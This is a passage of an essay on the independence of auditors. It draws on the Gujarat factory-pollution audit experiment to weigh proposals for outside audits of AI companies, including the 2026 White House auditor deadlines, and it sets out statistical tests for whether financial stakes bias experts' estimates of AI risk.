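The low price of audits suggested that the safeguards were failing. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some audits reportedly cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

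The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers randomly chose each factory's auditor, and the factory had to accept it.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
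- **Checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 and the next quarter 40,000, so average pay stayed the same.

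Late in the second year, engineers also made unannounced visits to factories under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements under both systems. For fine particles in smoke, the researchers looked at readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented figure to avoid attention.

| | Old system | New system |
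|---|---|---|
| Smoke readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all readings within the limit: auditors' figure minus engineers' | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of smoke readings exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants but did not end them. Auditors still reported far more smoke readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

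Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system. Their staff and training were the same at both kinds of factory, so the difference must have come from the rules they worked under rather than from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

### From honest reports to cleaner factories

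About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in wastewater, where pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

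The average reduction partly reflects a few factories that were extremely dirty under the old system. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings. They argue against the cap because those factories had records of violations and other high readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, but many of them still exceeded the limit.

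The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in under 10 percent of cases. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. An honest report was therefore a serious threat mainly to very dirty factories.

Accurate audits therefore reduced pollution where somebody was ready to act on them. If an AI auditor sends an honest report only to executives who want to release the model, the executives may learn of a danger and still release it.

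Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and omit some cleanup costs. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research center that runs such experiments, explains that software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice, and that factories pay a fixed price.

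### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers tested the parts of the new system together because 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the engineers' checks.

The evidence on two parts of the system is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to what they reported under the old one. No other part of the system changed then, but the researchers had to assume that nothing outside it did either, and that they had estimated the existing trends correctly.

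The evidence on checks comes from late visits to factories under the old system. Auditors whose clients had recently received a visit began to report more accurately at these factories, probably because they realized that engineers could now check those readings too.

Firms that worked under both systems reported differently at the two kinds of factory, even though they could have spent their extra income on better work everywhere. So the result is not simply due to auditors having more money.

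Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would be weaker alone. If auditors were paid centrally but not assigned, factories could keep shopping for lenient ones. If auditors were checked but not assigned, they could still attract clients by being known as lenient. Assigning auditors at the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements, and without checks, auditors could have just kept the extra pay.

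An AI company that copied only one part might therefore get little from it. Barring executives from choosing the auditor, for example, would do less if they could still negotiate the auditor's fee.

### Pollution readings and AI risk

Gujarat's auditors often shaded or invented their readings, and the new system gave them a reason to stop. The experiment provides much less evidence about motivated belief, because an engineer can measure smoke again and get roughly the right answer.

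Some AI audits can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 98 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack, a second team can repeat the test on the same version of the model. Rechecking a random fifth of results would be enough to make it risky for auditors to invent them, and the most accurate auditors could earn more, as in Gujarat.

However, if one auditor thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of escaping human control and another thinks 20 percent, no one can take a measurement to find out who is closer. Paying auditors to agree with a second team would reward them for guessing what that team will say. Assigning auditors and guaranteeing their fee would still help, because they would have no client to please when they formed their estimates, but we can't infer how much it would help from the Gujarat experiment.

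It also lasted only two years. The researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked. AI has few qualified testers, and many of them know each other, so collusion could start sooner.

### What six AI companies have agreed to

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would hire outside auditors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety" by December 31. The accord they had signed with the administration in September set no dates.

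Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee review whether it is keeping to the accord.

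The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired in December could still be working when the company releases its next model.

The order of the deadlines also gives the companies an advantage. Each hires its auditor up to a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. If the auditor measures the company against those standards, the company will have chosen both its auditor and the standards used in the audit.

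None of the five deadlines covers whether an auditor may own shares in the company, whether it may sell the company other services, or who will read its report. The companies could settle these points in their contracts with auditors. Anyone assessing an audit should ask to see the contract, because an auditor that the company can dismiss at any time is in the same position as the auditor with $7.5 million at risk.

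A board committee could help limit financial conflicts if it, rather than the chief executive, hired the auditor and received the full report. It would help more if its members owned no stock in the company.

### Proposals for stricter audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding system. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, works on audits of the most advanced AI developers. Some of his many co-authors work for organizations that test AI models, such as Apollo Research, and could get more work if audits became common, which is a reason to check the proposal for gaps that would benefit auditors.

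The proposed frontier AI audit is a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, based on deep access to confidential information. It would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models, because a company could otherwise pass by showing the auditor one safe product.

The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, with auditors relying heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

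These levels matter for independence because an auditor with no conflict can still repeat a biased claim if she has no way to check it. When a company announces it has passed an audit, outsiders need to know how much of the evidence came from its own staff.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they examine. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. People who moved between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting certain work. A nonprofit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the accounting oversight board supervises financial auditors.

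Disclosure alone would let an auditor keep her shares. Apollo Research's ban on evaluators with a financial interest is stricter, and a supervisory body could make such a ban a condition of accreditation.

| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Rule on holdings | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audit | The company's audit committee | The company | No direct investment in the client | The public sees the auditor's opinion |
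| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Not part of the reform | The factory and the regulator |
| White House deadlines | The company | Not specified; presumably the company | None | Not specified |
| Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms to prevent shopping | Alternatives to company payment urgently needed | Disclosure of financial ties | Full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators; a summary for others |

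Payment is the least settled part of the proposal. One option is to copy Gujarat's central fund. If the six companies each paid $5 million a year into a fund none of them controlled, it would have $30 million a year to spend on audits, and no company could punish its auditor by cutting the fee. The fund's managers would need protection too, since companies that voluntarily supply all the money could threaten to stop. A law requiring the payments would solve this.

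Moore and colleagues describe another option, which was proposed for financial audits. Companies would buy insurance against errors in their accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. Because the insurer would have to pay for mistakes, it would want to learn about problems early. The public could also learn from the premium, since an insurer worried about errors would charge more.

Insurance would suit AI accidents of moderate size. If a policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount from a $1 billion accident as from a $100 billion one, so it would have too little reason to pay for tests of the rarest and worst dangers. Auditors of those dangers would need other funding.

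### Whether a company should approve its auditors

AI companies have a serious objection to assigned auditors. A proper audit may require access to a model's internal workings, its training methods and the company's security weaknesses. A careless or dishonest auditor could leak them to a competitor or a hostile government. The argument is that a company will therefore show more to an auditor it trusts and has approved than to one a regulator assigns.

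The evidence from Gujarat doesn't resolve this objection, because a factory has less to fear from someone who measures its smoke than an AI developer has from an outside assessor. But developer approval also has a drawback. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors now usually get confidential access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Assessors therefore know that a harsh report could end their access. METR refuses AI companies' money, but it could still lose the access and computing credit that its work depends on.

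A company can protect its secrets without choosing its auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. These are weaker precedents for assigned auditors, because the company usually chose the outsider, but they show that contracts and controlled rooms can protect valuable information.

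An accrediting body could check auditors' security in advance and then assign one at random, while letting the company reject a limited number. Suppose five auditors qualify and one of them is lenient. A company with a free choice will pick the lenient one, but random assignment gives it only a 20 percent chance of getting that auditor. Rejecting one of the others raises the chance to 25 percent, and rejecting three raises it to 50 percent. One rejection would let a company avoid an auditor with close ties to a competitor. For any further rejection, the company should have to give the accrediting body specific evidence of a security risk.

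Changing auditors every year would waste much of what they learn about a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex. A three-year assignment would give an AI auditor time to learn, as long as the company can't end it early and the auditor can't take a job or a consulting contract there soon afterwards.

The company could still obstruct an auditor it dislikes by answering slowly or withholding records. The contract should list the access the auditor must receive and require her to report every refusal to the board and the regulator. If the company refuses to show her the test results for a new model, she should decline to give an opinion on the model, and the company should not be able to announce that it has passed an audit.

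## Testing whether judgments changed

To find out whether a remedy changed estimates of AI risk, researchers have to compare the estimates with each other or with what happens later. They cannot take a second measurement, as engineers in Gujarat did to check reports of factory smoke.

Five tests can help, though selection can distort them, because the people who join, stay or answer may differ from those who don't.

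| Test | Shaded reports | Motivated belief | What selection does to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before and after a remedy | In signed estimates | In private estimates, mixed with the effect of new evidence | People who leave drop out of the second average |
| Same evidence for people with and without a stake | In signed estimates | In private estimates | Can explain the whole difference, unless chance decides who has the stake |
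| Private estimates against public ones | Yes | No | Misses people who have left |
| Reviewers assigned by chance | Yes, combined with belief | Yes, combined with shading | Makes the cases alike, but not the reviewers |
| Forecasts scored against outcomes | In public forecasts | In private forecasts | Leaves out models that nobody released |

### Estimates before and after

Suppose an AI company's directors privately estimate, on average, an 8 percent chance that a new model will cause serious harm. They then sell their stock, and six months later their average estimate is 15 percent. The sale may have removed a bias, but the directors may also have seen worse test results in the meantime.

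A survey at Harvard University had similar problems. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience, before and after a talk by Soares, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of this danger. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. They had no comparison group and note that listeners may have felt social pressure to give higher figures. Directors who have just sold their stock could feel a similar pressure to sound more worried.

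An outside panel can show how much opinion is changing anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes asking the panel a question from 2025 again. If the directors' average rises by 7 points after the sale, and outside experts' average on the same question rises by 5 over the same months, the sale probably explains only about 2 points of the directors' change.

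### Letting chance decide who sells first

A company could instead give the same test results to staff with and without stock and compare their judgments. But people who turn down stock may be more worried about AI to begin with. Choosing by lot who gets stock would remove this difference.

Suppose the company plans to exchange all its evaluators' stock for cash. It randomly picks half of them to exchange in January, and the rest wait until July. In April, everyone reads the same results, gives a private estimate of the risk to an outside researcher, and signs a memo for the executives. The averages might look like this:

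| Invented averages in April | Private estimate | Signed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Still own stock | 12% | 7% |
| Exchanged stock in January | 18% | 16% |

Owning stock lowers the signed estimate by 9 points. Six of these points also appear in the private estimates, so they reflect motivated belief, and the other three reflect shading. Evaluators without stock still shade their memos by 2 points, perhaps because their managers read them.

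This test might understate the benefit of never having owned stock, since bias can persist after someone gives up their stake. The researcher should also ask anyone who resigns before April for an estimate. If those who left were more worried than those who stayed, the company also has a selection problem.

### Comparing private and public views

A company that doesn't want to change anyone's pay can still compare private estimates with signed ones. This would expose people who sign estimates they don't privately believe, but not people whose financial interests have biased what they believe.

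Some AI company employees hold views they would rather not express under their own names. In July 2026, many employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by July 28, nearly a quarter, did so anonymously. We don't know their reasons, or how many others agreed but didn't sign.

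People on a small team may doubt that a survey is anonymous, but a coin toss can hide what each of them believes. Suppose a researcher asks 100 employees whether they put the chance of serious harm above 10 percent. Each secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 10 or so came from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent think the risk is that high. Nobody can tell from a yes what an individual believes, but with only 100 people, the true share could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 40 percent.

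### Assigning reviewers by chance

Courts assign judges to cases at random, and an AI company could assign reviewers to models in the same way. This would stop reviewers with stock from choosing the safest models. But if reviewers with stock delayed fewer releases than those without, the reason might still be that optimists keep their shares.

The test would also be slow. If reviewers who own stock delayed 20 percent of releases and reviewers without stock delayed 40 percent, reliably detecting that difference would take about 80 decisions by each group, or eight years at 20 releases a year. The company could learn faster by having one reviewer from each group assess every model separately, then drawing lots to decide whose recommendation counts.

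### Scoring forecasts

Scoring can show which group was closer to the truth if the events are common enough. Suppose reviewers with stock give each of 20 models a 5 percent chance of a serious security failure, and reviewers without stock give each a 20 percent chance. The first group expects one failure and the second expects four. If the true chance is 20 percent, the company would see one failure or none only about 7 percent of the time.

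Scoring works badly for catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if it progresses slowly, and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. Suppose two people gave those two probabilities for the same scenario. If no catastrophe happened, we would learn almost nothing about who was right, because one gave that outcome a 99.92 percent chance and the other 99 percent.

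The institute also asks about events that people can check sooner, such as how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2026. An AI company could ask these questions of staff who own stock and staff who don't. A good score would show that someone can forecast cybercrime, but not necessarily that they can forecast human extinction.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose removing a stake raises people's average estimate of a risk by 10 points, and individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. With *σ* for the standard deviation and *d* for the difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

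*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* ÷ *d*)² = 2 × 7.84 × 4 = 62.7

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. Because the spread must be estimated from the same data, a small correction raises the required size to about 64 people per group, or 128 in total. A comparison of two boards of seven could reliably detect only a difference of more than 30 points.

The real spread may be wider. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports standard deviations of 22 to 26 points in researchers' 2023 answers to three versions of a question about human extinction. With that much spread, a test would need roughly 80 to 110 people per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as the 6-point difference in private estimates in the example above, would take about 175 people per group.

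Measuring each person twice reduces the number of people needed, because someone who starts out unusually worried will probably still be unusually worried later. If the correlation between people's first and second estimates is 0.8, a test that compares how much each group changed needs only about 26 people per group. A company with thousands of employees could run this test, but a board is too small.

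Researchers would have to pool many boards to test them. Members of one board talk to each other and read the same briefings, so seven members provide less information than seven strangers. If the correlation between members' estimates is 0.2, the number of people required in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2, to about 141, or 20 boards. Recording estimates before members discuss them might lower the correlation to 0.05, and 12 boards per group would then be enough.

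Pooling would also require all the boards to answer the same question, such as how likely a model is to cause $1 billion of damage within a year of its release. Since different companies' models carry different risks, every board should also assess one shared set of test results. A university or regulator could collect the answers and publish only averages. Companies would need to commit to taking part before they knew their own figures, so that those with embarrassing ones couldn't withhold them.

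### Estimates by employer

Researchers have compared the views of AI experts in companies and universities, with mixed results. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent in both industry and academia put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) likewise found no systematic differences between its panelists from industry, academia and policy.

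University and company experts differ on other questions. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. The two groups had similar confidence in government, so company experts weren't simply more trusting of institutions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and found that those in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

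The influence of jobs and stock on judgment could explain these differences, but so could other factors. People who trust AI companies are more willing to work for them, and employees may know about safeguards that professors have never seen. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, so a comparison should also account for what people have read.

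A small survey shows how large the effect of selection might be. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their users intended. Respondents from MIRI averaged 80 percent, and those from OpenAI about 21 percent. If people join MIRI because they already expect disaster, stock can't be the main reason for such a gap. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, where Bensinger also worked, and he warned that knowing his views might have influenced the answers.

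None of these results compares people by how much stock they own. "Industry" includes people at companies that don't build advanced AI, and a professor may own AI shares or consult for an AI company. A more useful survey would ask people roughly how large their holdings are and what estimate they would have given before acquiring them.

### Whether trust follows quality

Testing whether a remedy reassures the public is much easier than testing whether it changes judgments, because researchers can recruit thousands of readers. Distrust is widespread, with 59 percent of US adults telling Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly.

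But reassurance is only useful if people trust good judgments more than bad ones. Most clients in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advice game followed their advisers, many of whom had followed their commissions. To see whether independence or disclosure would help, an experiment should vary both the reviewer's stake and the quality of the review. Suppose it produced these results:

| Invented share of readers who trust the report | Careful tests | Careless tests |
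|---|---|---|
| Reviewer discloses owning stock | 50% | 40% |
| Reviewer owns no stock | 70% | 60% |

Here, independence adds 20 points to readers' trust and careful testing adds only 10, so more readers trust a careless report by an independent reviewer than a careful one by a stockholder. Detecting a 10-point difference between two of these reports would take about 350 readers per report. A company could run this experiment in a few days, whereas measuring the effect on directors' judgments might take years. The company may therefore learn that a panel reassures people long before it learns whether the panel judges better.

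### Interests other than money

After selling her stock, the safety officer may still care what her friends on the development team think of her. A researcher who has said for years that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent might be embarrassed to lower that estimate to 2 percent. Others may want to please a funder, get a job, or defend a political view, such as that AI should advance freely or that it should stop altogether.

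People who warn about AI can have all these interests too. Some critics say that talk of extinction serves AI companies by making their products seem powerful. Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026) cites a 2024 study for the argument that such talk can steer public debate toward the interests of a few companies and away from existing harms such as fraud and discrimination. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. They also criticize the survey by Grace and colleagues, partly because it belongs to a series run by an organization that focuses on existential risk.

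The two surveys are consistent, because a researcher can worry most about criminals misusing AI and still see a 5 percent chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues described their survey only vaguely in the invitations so that people with strong views wouldn't be more likely to answer. Checks for such a bias found none large enough to affect the results much.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic partly answers the charge of a financial motive. Huxiu reports that he left about two months before his equity was due to vest and said he therefore had no motive to inflate the company's value. He could still have wanted attention, and his post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But he could hardly have counted on that when he gave up the equity.

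It also helps to ask people who don't work in AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, so career interests are unlikely to explain the experts' concern about harm on that scale. Career interests could explain more of their concern about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried. But experts may understand the danger better.

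Motives alone don't show whether a warning or a reassurance is correct. An institution can still limit financial conflicts by putting people with different views on a panel, asking them for private estimates before they meet, and funding them in advance for several years. Researchers could also check whether people's estimates change after they move between AI companies and safety nonprofits, though some may move because they have already changed their minds.

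### When appearance helps and when it harms

Apparent independence can be valuable even if it doesn't change a judgment. If hospitals distrust a safe medical model because the executives who approved it own stock, approval by a panel that owns none could help patients sooner. People may also take a warning more seriously if it comes from someone with no stake. If one AI company says the whole industry should slow down, its competitors may suspect it of trying to hold them back.

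The harm comes when other people check less because they feel reassured. Suppose 100 dangerous models come up for release. The company's own review stops 60, and a regulator retests half of the other 40 and catches all 20, so the remaining 20 reach the public.

The company then appoints a panel whose members own no stock. If the panel is no better than the old review, and the regulator is reassured enough to retest only one model in ten, 36 dangerous models get through. Even if the panel is better and stops 75, about 22 of the remaining 25 get through at that retest rate, which is more than before. With the better panel, the regulator could safely cut its retests to one in five, but no lower.
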